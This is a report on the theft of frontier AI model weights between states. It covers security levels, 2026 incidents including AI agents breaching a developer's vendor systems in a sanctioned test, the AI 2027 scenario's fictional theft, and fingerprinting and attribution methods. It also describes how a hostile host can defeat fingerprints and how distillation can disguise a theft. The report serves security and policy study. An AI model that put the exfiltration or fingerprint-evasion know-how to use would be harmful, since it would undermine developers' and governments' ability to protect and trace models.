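# Detected theft of frontier AI model weights as a trigger for crisis between states

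## What model weights are and what has been stolen so far

The detected theft of a frontier AI model is a hypothetical event in which one state learns that a rival has copied the most capable AI system built by the first state's companies. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best models existing at the time. Security researchers, forecasters and designers of exercises study the event because a lead in AI that took months or years to build could shrink at once. The government that lost it would have to choose among protest, retaliation, sabotage of the rival's programme and faster AI development at home. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model. The idea still appears in many published scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and it has precedents in the espionage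 around earlier strategic technologies such as the atomic bomb.

### A file of numbers

A thief who stole an AI model would copy a file of numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, works by predicting text. It turns the words it receives into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. When training starts, they are random and the predictions are useless. The training software runs the model over a stretch of text, checks each prediction against the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward good answers instead of matching text, but they also work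 by changing the weights.

Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into finding the right values for its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that a single chip would need thousands of years to do the computing behind GPT-4. Once the weights exist, they can be copied and used without repeating any of that work. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive anyone can buy in a shop.

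Rebuilding the model without the file would take all the chips, data and unpublished improvements to the training method that went into it. RAND names only two requirements for someone who has the file: computing power to run the model, which it estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, the plan that fixes how many layers the model has and where in the calculation each weight belongs. An attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights in any case, because it is short and many engineers have to know it.

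To run a stolen model, a thief also needs chips, software and skilled engineers. A model's weights must fit in the memory of the chips running it, and one AI chip has far less than two terabytes, so even a single copy of a model that size needs a group of chips wired closely together. Software has to split the work among them, and the developer's own software may suit only the developer's machines, so the thief needs engineers who have run large models before. A state with an AI industry has such engineers, but a criminal gang probably doesn't have enough of them. Serving millions of users would take far more than one running copy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on attackers' motives, Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.

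A thief gains a model free of its owner's rules. A developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts only while the model runs on machines it controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a paper on models that companies use in-house, warns that adversaries with a copy could retrain it to remove its safety measures. It counts these internal models among the high-value targets, but judges that they are probably no easier to steal than models already on public sale, and possibly harder.

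### Weights, secrets and distillation

Weight theft means copying the file without the developer's permission; the owner keeps the original. In the best-known public example, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, appeared on the open internet in March 2023. No state was involved, and Meta could not recall the weights.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training better models, such as a change to the training recipe or a finding about which data help. Many of them fit in a paragraph, and an engineer can take one simply by remembering it. A hidden microphone can also pick one up, so the case of the recorder in an OpenAI conference room, described below, is an alleged attempt to steal secrets rather than weights.

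Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which copies some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights. American agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

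Stolen weights become dated as the victim trains newer models, while stolen secrets remain useful for the thief's next model and the one after. Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer made the model, unless the company trained it on internal documents, in which case a thief might get it to repeat what it had learned from them. A reader of the essay doubted even that, arguing that current models do not recite the methods behind their own training. Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well, so a government that discovers one loss has reason to suspect the other. Distillation is the most visible of these losses to the developer, because the questions arrive through its own service and it can keep a record of them.

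Weights and secrets also differ enormously in size. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, compares 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the first "around a million times lower". The ratio is actually two billion, since 2 terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes and a kilobyte is 10³. The correct figure strengthens Dean's argument that secrets are much harder to guard than weights.

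A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, too little for anyone watching network traffic for unusually large transfers to notice. Two terabytes is easier to notice, but spread evenly over the two months that Dean allows for a theft, it comes to about 390 kilobytes a second, well within the capacity of an ordinary home connection. The size of the file therefore protects it only if somebody limits or counts what leaves the data centre. Dean regards restricting the fast connections out of the building as the main technical hurdle to better protection. RAND is fairly hopeful about this, because few of the people who use a model need to read the weights themselves. A company can put the file behind an interface that answers requests without releasing the weights. But customers expect the model to be online all day, so the company cannot use the simplest defence, which is to disconnect the machines.

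### How well the laboratories guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at SL3 should be able to stop attackers of the third class but not the fourth. Dean summarises the classes as follows.

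| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget, up to | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Several days | No figure |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | $10,000 | Several weeks | No figure |
| SL3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
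| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

RAND stresses that these are thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two rows. The fourth row matters most for relations between states. According to Dean's summary, more than 100 operations of that class take place worldwide every year. SL4 operations are therefore routine for intelligence agencies, and a laboratory below SL4 is exposed to them.

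Dean also defines "stopping" for weights as having a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them in under two months. That is a high bar for a private company, but a state that wants the weights can try more than once. If attempts were independent, a laboratory that just met this standard would have about an even chance of losing its weights within 14 attempts (0.95¹⁴ is roughly 0.49). Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn and defenders fix the weaknesses they find. For secrets, Dean uses a separate standard, which requires the defender to keep an attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the month's most important 10 kilobytes.

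Dean judged in April 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for their weights, and that Google, with the habits of an older technology company, might be at SL3. The obstacle to SL3 was that it requires a defence against disgruntled or compromised insiders, and Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights in their daily research. Dean was more pessimistic about secrets, and thought a fairly amateur attempt to steal them might succeed. These are a forecaster's judgements, informed in part by anonymous polls of security professionals, and not the findings of an audit. Dean expected the leading American companies to remain at SL2 until 2026, when the growing value of their models would give them a reason to improve security.

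More recent assessments are less specific. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that some developers have committed to stopping criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. A commitment is weaker evidence than a test, and they also warn that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields for *AI Security Priorities*, and concluded that the laboratories face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to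 AI companies, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring the firm business. Deterrence by governments is not obviously one of these, so the conflict of interest is less of a concern for that finding than for others.

Neither of these 2026 sources places a named company on RAND's scale, so Dean's estimates remain the most precise ones here, although they are twenty months old and the companies may well have moved up since. According to all three sources, a company without help would find it very hard to stop a determined effort by a leading state.

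### The record of theft

Surprisingly, given defences like these, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None has come to light since, as of early December 2026.

RAND counts at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a model then among the world's best leaked irretrievably. The cases are LLaMA and a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. On a strict reading of "copying without permission", these leaks could count as thefts. They are poor examples of a trigger for crisis between states, though, because a leak onto the internet gives everybody the file, so no rival gains a private advantage. The developer also learns of the loss from the same public posts as everyone else.

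Nobody has publicly established such a theft, but the lack of public reports since then is weak evidence about what states have done in secret. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company or government that does notice may choose not to disclose it.

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the theft of model weights but did not involve it. In April, Anthropic began investigating a claim that members of a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through an outside vendor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim concerned unauthorised use of the model. A developer can end such use by shutting the users out, but nobody can shut out a thief who has a copy of the weights on their own machines.

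The intrusion that became public on 26 October reached more of Anthropic's internal information. Cathedral, a security startup only months old, set AI agents to look for weaknesses under a programme in which Anthropic authorises outsiders to test its systems. Its four founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's disbanded cost-cutting office. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages that discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of business systems and said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, from the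 Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), adds that the researchers also reached some business contact details and basic account records.

The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. According to Anthropic's side, as reported by Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Cathedral spent days attacking the company's own software without success before it turned to the vendors' products, and Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. If this is right, the episode is mildly reassuring about the security of weights. It is much less reassuring about algorithmic secrets, because meeting transcripts and staff messages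 about advanced models could well contain a useful method that takes only a kilobyte to describe. An unnamed official in the Trump administration suggested that if a new startup could do this, China might not be far behind.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed an engineer coming in and checking behind the television. Agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had "no indications" that the engineer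 had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings, and it does not accuse any foreign government. An employee's nationality is not evidence of a state's involvement, and a company can identify within days who planted a device without knowing whether anyone sent that person.

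### When a theft becomes a crisis

The crisis this report examines begins only if the victim detects the theft of its weights, its government blames a particular state, and that government believes it has lost its lead. An undetected theft may change the balance of power, but the victim can't react to it. If the government can't tell who was responsible, it will be angry but unsure whom to confront. And if officials think the copy will be out of date in weeks, or that the thief has too few chips to make much use of it, they have grounds for a protest or a prosecution but little reason to consider an attack.

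The last condition concerns what officials believe, and they may overrate a stolen model, blame the wrong country, or fear a theft that never took place. The US government has already acted on a concern that fell short of theft. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in June 2026 worries about Chinese access to Mythos helped send the Trump administration into a panic, and it moved to restrict access to two of Anthropic's newest models. Those worries were about who could use a model that Anthropic had put on sale.

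## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of such a crisis is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might overtake human abilities by the end of 2027. In the story, China steals the leading American model. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Romeo Dean, who also judged in April 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

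AI 2027 is intended as a forecast, not a recommendation. It describes one possible future in detail because vague claims are hard to check. In November 2025 its authors added a note that they do not know when AGI will arrive. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They consider their account of events up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows. The theft is set in February 2027, in the more speculative part, and as of early December 2026 that date is still two months away.

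US Vice President JD Vance has indicated in an interview that he read the story. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites that interview to support its complaint that, whatever the authors intended, people broadly take the story as a warning about competition with China and not about unsafe AI. If officials read it that way, the assumptions behind the theft matter more than they would in ordinary fiction.

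### A thief who expects one chance

The plot follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research, so anyone who stole a copy would gain faster research as well as a capable model. China's General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, now starts to merge the country's AI research into a collective under DeepCent and orders a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

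Chinese spies already routinely steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal because the company has reached security level 3 (SL3), which should stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. China's hackers think they can steal the weights with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal.

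In AI 2027, China waits before stealing a model. As an invented example, suppose the chance of success would fall from 60% now to 40% in six months. Waiting would make sense only if the later model were worth more than one and a half times as much to the thief, who would also spend those six months without a stolen model.

The theft was a plausible prediction to people who work on AI security. Dean polled participants at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and 21 of the 27 who answered agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about the defences.

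### The theft and the American response

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps for its own research instead of releasing it. According to a footnote in the edition of *AI 2027* that the AI Futures Project posted on an online forum, 200 employees and 50 American officials know the model's full capabilities. The project also contains several Chinese spies, many of whom act under coercion, for instance because they have family in China. OpenBrain had agreed to show models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, so the institute hears nothing and the British government knows less about Agent-2 than Beijing does.

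In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in hacking, because Agent-2 is almost as good at it as the best humans and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but other cabinet officials call this premature. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He leaves OpenBrain in private hands and adds security requirements to its defence contract. The changes come too late, because China's leaders have also recognised Agent-2's value and order its theft.

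Nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027 would probably not have saved the weights. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about twelve months to raise a company from SL3 to SL5. On that estimate, the government would have had to step in early in 2026, when OpenBrain had only Agent-1 and China's leader had not yet committed to the race.

Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an abnormal transfer. The company's leaders learn of it and tell the White House. Detection this fast is a generous assumption, and the forecasts in the scenario's own supplement are less optimistic. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month, and the workshop participants he polled gave that slightly less than even odds. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepCent needs about a month, with Agent-2's help, to run its chips almost as efficiently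 as the Americans run theirs. A president who learned of the theft a month later would be too late to disrupt DeepCent's work before the stolen model became useful.

AI 2027 makes the culprit obvious. It describes the signs of a state's operation as "unmistakable", and nobody in the story asks which state it was. Yet such signs would show only that some state was responsible, and Russia is trying to steal the same model that month. Russia fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places, but American officials could not be sure of that on the first morning. The story never shows them ruling Russia out. A real president would need them to do so before ordering retaliation, and might have to wait while advisers pressed for a quick response.

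The story has no such delay. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage. China has by now moved 40% of its AI computing power to the Tianwan site, where it has cut outside connections and restricted what each group of staff can see. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, but neither uses them.

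The sabotage fails because China prepared for it before it stole anything. Dean explains that China feared American cyberattacks would decide the race, so it started building an isolated site in mid-2026. The timing is tight. After publication a reader, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the supplement had DeepCent reaching SL3 in late 2026, whereas the story implied early 2027, once the researchers had moved to the isolated site. The AI 2027 team agreed that the later date was more consistent but left the figures unchanged because the gap was minor. The gap is minor for a forecast of the whole year, but the American cyberattacks begin in February 2027, so a slip of a few more months would leave DeepCent exposed when the president wants to attack it.

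If the attacks had succeeded, Washington might have considered the matter settled, because much of China's gain from the theft would have been undone without involving soldiers. Alternatively, China might have retaliated. AI 2027 avoids choosing between these outcomes by making China hard to hurt.

### August 2027

For the next six months, the Americans concentrate on security and their own research. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. One remaining spy continues to pass algorithmic secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps employees and catches the spy in August.

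By then AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House has begun to take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking. Defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar. The president's staff prepare for the possibility that the United States will lose its lead. Under one plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project concedes that this would be extremely difficult, politically and legally, if the competitors' chief executives resisted, but suggests that the government might win them over by bringing them into the project.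 The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

China's position has worsened despite the theft. DeepCent has improved the stolen Agent-2 with further training, but a lack of chips limits it to half OpenBrain's pace. It is two months behind, and new American export restrictions make the gap more likely to grow than shrink. China's hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Even the doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people into a data centre.

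Both governments also consider a treaty. American diplomats discuss how the two countries might verify a halt in research, and note that large data centres are hard to hide. But officials in Washington prefer to extend the American lead. China fears losing the race and so has more reason to want limits, yet its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. The theft may have made trust harder to establish, but AI 2027 instead attributes the failure to the general preference for staying ahead.

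In February, the president retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks. The Pentagon's August plan is for a future in which the American lead is in danger, not a delayed punishment for the theft. In August, OpenBrain is ahead and pulling away. The theft in *AI 2027* therefore leads to sabotage and military signalling, but not directly to a military attack. The two governments later consider war because of the race as a whole.

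In the comments on the launch post for *AI 2027*, one reader doubted that China would be so patient, arguing that if the Chinese Communist Party took the forecast seriously, it should probably "blockade Taiwan tomorrow", since nothing else would equalise access to chips within a few years. China would have to weigh the risks against the chance that AI develops slowly enough for its own chip industry to catch up, and the reader doubted that it could blockade the island without escalation. The objection is a good one, because the theft in the story only postpones the question of a blockade. China's leaders discuss one as early as mid-2026, before the theft, and are discussing Taiwan again by August 2027 because the theft has given them a better model but no more chips.

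### One theft or several

In AI 2027, China never obtains the weights of Agent-3 or its successors. Asked about this online, a co-author called the choice between one theft and several "a toss up" and gave two reasons for stopping at one. First, OpenBrain and the American security agencies could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower. Second, China would be only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so a second theft would bring it little benefit and require much more effort.

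Agent-3 is a file of about 10 terabytes, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a thief would need more than three months to get it out with most fast connections closed. If DeepCent is two months behind and keeps pace, it will have built an equally good model before the copy is complete. A larger Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see the preparations.

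The reader who had raised the question thought it naive to expect a determined state with insiders to succeed only once or twice, and asked whether China could instead distil the models from their outputs. Another participant, who had commented on the scenario before its release but was not one of its authors, defended the original reasoning but now guesses that China would have stolen again, taking the results of the later rounds of training from Agent-3 or Agent-4 and probably the full weights as well. Developers have moved towards smaller models with more of that later training, and a thief may be able to compress a model further than the authors assumed. Either change weakens a defence that relies on file size. If transferring 10 terabytes takes three months, one terabyte would take about nine days at the same rate.

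Banerjee is also torn. He writes in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that attackers might have only "one chance", but that he would not be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. If the trend towards smaller models continues, the argument that there would be only one theft becomes weaker.

 

A second theft would matter more than the first because the later models are more capable. Agent-2 helps human researchers, whereas Agent-4, which OpenBrain builds in September 2027, is better at AI research than any of them. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that losing such a system would leave American laboratories with no lead to use for making AI safe. It would also change which government felt more pressure to act. In the story, China's hawks can argue for action against Taiwan because China is falling behind and has lost its last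 spy. That argument would be weaker if DeepCent had Agent-4. The officials in Washington who asked for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres would have a stronger case, since tighter security would have failed to protect the lead.

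## How a government would learn of a theft and identify the thief

In AI 2027, the White House learns of the theft within hours and never doubts who did it. The security specialists Dean polled for the scenario expected discovery to be slower and less certain. At an online workshop in January 2025, ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. Dean adjusted the figure slightly upward because the government in the scenario is already watching AI closely.

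Ten participants are too few to justify reporting the estimate of 46.9% to a decimal place. If the figure is an average, one participant moving from 20% to 80% would have raised it by six points, to 52.9%. The other 53.1% includes both a government that learns of the theft in week six and one that never learns of it. Much depends on the source of the news, which could be the developer's own monitoring, spies in the rival's programme, the behaviour of the stolen model, or a jump in the rival's abilities that officials struggle to explain.

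### The developer's own monitoring

A developer that measures what leaves its data centres could catch a thief while the weights are still being copied. It would know which file was going out and how much had gone, and it might cut the connection before the rest followed. This is the fastest way to detect a theft, but skilled intruders also work hard to evade it.

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for other organisations, measures how long intruders stay in a network before anyone discovers them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds figures from the same research.

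| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Typical time before discovery |
|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days |
| Cases the victim discovered | About 9 days |
| Cases an outsider reported | 25 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a tool for long-term hidden access | Up to nearly 400 days |

A state's attempt to steal model weights would belong with the espionage cases. A thief copying at a steady rate of two terabytes in two months could take about a quarter of the file in 14 days, or two full copies in 122 days. These amounts are somewhat too high, because the thief has to find the weights before copying them. But the table also overstates how quickly defenders detect intrusions, because it leaves out those that nobody has discovered.

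Even if moving such a large file exposes the thief, a laboratory may lack the records to work out what happened. Kutscher warns that organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. A laboratory that discovered a year-old intrusion might never establish how the intruders got in or whether they took the weights, so its government would have cause for alarm but be unable to prove a theft.

Developers have had more success detecting distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. A developer would have no such record of a thief using stolen weights.

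The government also has to hear about the theft from the company. According to the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted, the second most important measure in AI security is trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among laboratories, industry and government. That ranking suggests they think the present arrangements are inadequate.

### Spies in the rival's programme

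Intelligence agencies might learn of a theft from inside the rival's programme even if the developer had noticed nothing. A well-placed spy or an intercepted message could reveal who ordered the operation, where the copy is and whether it is running yet, none of which the developer's network logs can show.

If the agencies already had a source in place, they could learn of the theft before it happened, by seeing the preparations, or years afterwards. Dean's January 2025 participants also considered a Chinese government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen partly to keep spies out. They gave a 31.7% chance that it would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, compared with 51% for an equivalent American project. On those odds, the United States would probably have nobody inside. In Dean's own forecast, China removes the last compromised employee from its project by May 2027,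 three months after the fictional theft.

Even a spy on the research staff may know only that a much better model has appeared, since a careful government would tell few people where it came from. A single source can also repeat a rumour, or a story that the rival planted to look stronger than it is. Officials would want independent evidence to confirm the report.

### Recognising the model by its answers

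If a rival puts a stolen model online, the owner can query it and check for a fingerprint, which is behaviour that identifies a model. A developer can plant a fingerprint before any theft. In *KinGuard* (2026), the developer trains its model on a private collection of invented stories about family relationships. To test a suspect model, the developer gives it the opening of a story and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. A model that was not trained on the stories could match them only by chance.

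Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, mark a model by training it to follow a secret set of patterns rather than to memorize particular responses. The patterns govern how ideas relate to each other in the concluding sentences of the model's answers, but only on one subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. The wording still varies from answer to answer. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts the conclusions that fit the patterns.

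Some conclusions will fit by accident. From tests on models without the fingerprint, Sun and colleagues put the accidental rate at no more than 2.95 in 100. They wanted at most one false accusation in 1,000 tests, and a standard statistical bound then gives the threshold:

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5, which they round up to 22.

The owner claims a suspect model only if it scores above 22. Fingerprinted models passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition that the team tested, including after compression and further training, and none of the unmarked models passed. The models were small, with about three to seven billion weights, and the bound holds only if the suspect resembles the models used to estimate the rate of accidental matches.

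In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a new model on a fingerprinted model's answers, and the new model passed the test even when only 5% of those answers dealt with the chosen subject. A match therefore shows that the suspect descends from the victim's model, but a government cannot tell from the match alone whether the weights were copied or the model was distilled. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether two models share weights from the question of whose answers a model learned from.

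A thief could make theft look like distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes training a second model on about 20 million tokens of text from a model with a watermark, a statistical preference for certain words. The second model inherited the watermark and lost only 2 to 3% in accuracy, although its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was about a fifth worse. If a state used stolen weights to train a second model this way and released only that model, the watermark would look like evidence of ordinary distillation.

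The thief also controls the machine that answers the questions. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting methods as a hostile host could. Using small models, they defeated most of the methods completely with little loss of usefulness. Sun and colleagues' later method was not among the ten. They tested it themselves against altered questions and answers, which is less demanding than an attack by someone who wants it to fail. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) still describes the general problem as unsolved, and points out that unrelated models can give identical answers because they know the same public facts.

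A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can instead compare the model's ordinary output with that of the suspected copy. *TokenPrint* (2026) does this with 250 test passages per model, but models that share no weights can also produce similar output, and the paper recommends using the results to form hypotheses for closer study. It would be sensible for an intelligence agency to use them the same way.

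Comparing the weights themselves would be more conclusive. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a few hundred megabytes of a model's file and compares them with known models. In a test on 15 published models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and made no false match in 107 other pairings. A distilled model would not match, because its weights come from its own training. Matching weights would therefore be strong evidence of copying. But the test requires the rival's file, so unless the rival publishes it, the government would again depend on spies to obtain it.

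Investigators may disagree about whether one model was derived from another even when the weights are public. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. This dispute was between two Chinese companies, over a model anyone could download. Bin Adil and Aamir concluded that a false accusation is the worst error such a tool can produce, and they phrase every positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation". A government relying only on this measurement could not tell its allies much more than that.

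Any of these tests might take hours or days once the owner has access to the suspected copy, but the owner may never get that access. In AI 2027, DeepCent uses its stolen model for research and would have no reason to let an American company test it.

### A rival's sudden improvement

Officials without access to the model may still notice that a rival has caught up faster than they thought possible. How strongly this suggests theft depends on how often a rival would catch up that fast without stealing. They can work out the probability of theft with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

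Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the rival has stolen the leading model. They expect a sudden jump 90% of the time after a theft and 30% of the time without one. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a theft, and 18 of those would show a jump. The other 80 would involve no theft, but 24 of them would show a jump as well. Of the 42 jumps, then, 18 follow a theft:

P(theft | jump) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

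The jump more than doubles the probability that the rival stole the weights, but only to 43%. If a government retaliated on this evidence alone, then in 57 cases out of 100 it would be punishing a theft that never happened. A 43% chance is easily enough to justify less drastic steps, such as searching the developer's network, preserving its logs and telling intelligence agencies what to look for.

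The 30% may well be too low. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster and further than they would on their own. If officials raised the 30% to 60% for that reason, the chance of theft after a jump would fall to 27%. Under the original assumptions, an agency that started at 50% instead of 20% would reach 75%. Two agencies could therefore look at the same Chinese model and give the president opposite advice without either making an arithmetic mistake.

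A fingerprint could move the estimate much further. If a stolen model would always match, and a model that was not stolen would match only once in 1,000 tests, the rate Sun and colleagues aimed for, a match would raise the estimate from 43% to more than 99%. But widespread distillation makes a real theft harder to prove. If there is an even chance that an innocent rival has distilled the victim's model, and that its model would match for that reason, a match raises the estimate only to 60%.

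Inferring a theft from a jump in a rival's capabilities is also slow, because outsiders can't see the jump until the rival releases the model or uses it visibly, which may be months after the theft. If a state keeps its copy for internal research, outsiders see no jump.

### Attributing the theft to a state

A government that has proved the theft still has to decide who was responsible. Hackers in China might work for an intelligence service, for an AI company that wants to catch up, or for themselves, planning to sell the weights. An employee acting alone might copy the weights first and look for a buyer later. In every case, the copy could end up in the same data centre and the victim's lead would shrink just as much, but the justification for punishing the Chinese state would differ.

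According to Defense One (2026), American officials judged in a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese firms that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Awareness is a weaker charge than ordering or paying for an operation. A finding of awareness could support a protest to Beijing and penalties for the companies, but a president who wanted to sabotage a national AI programme would need evidence that the state had directed the theft or taken possession of what was stolen.

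Technical evidence may identify the wrong party. Help Net Security reports that in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another, typically within 22 seconds. Five or more groups also exploited a single flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that year. Investigators can therefore learn how a thief got in and still have little evidence of who took the file. Catching an insider can leave the same question unanswered, as it did in the case of the recorder at OpenAI.

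Gekker and colleagues are fairly confident that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, often to the specific group responsible, but they judge that publicly credible proof is harder to obtain. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, likewise calls public attribution a political challenge as well as a technical one. A president could be sure who stole the weights and still fail to persuade anyone who had not seen the intelligence.

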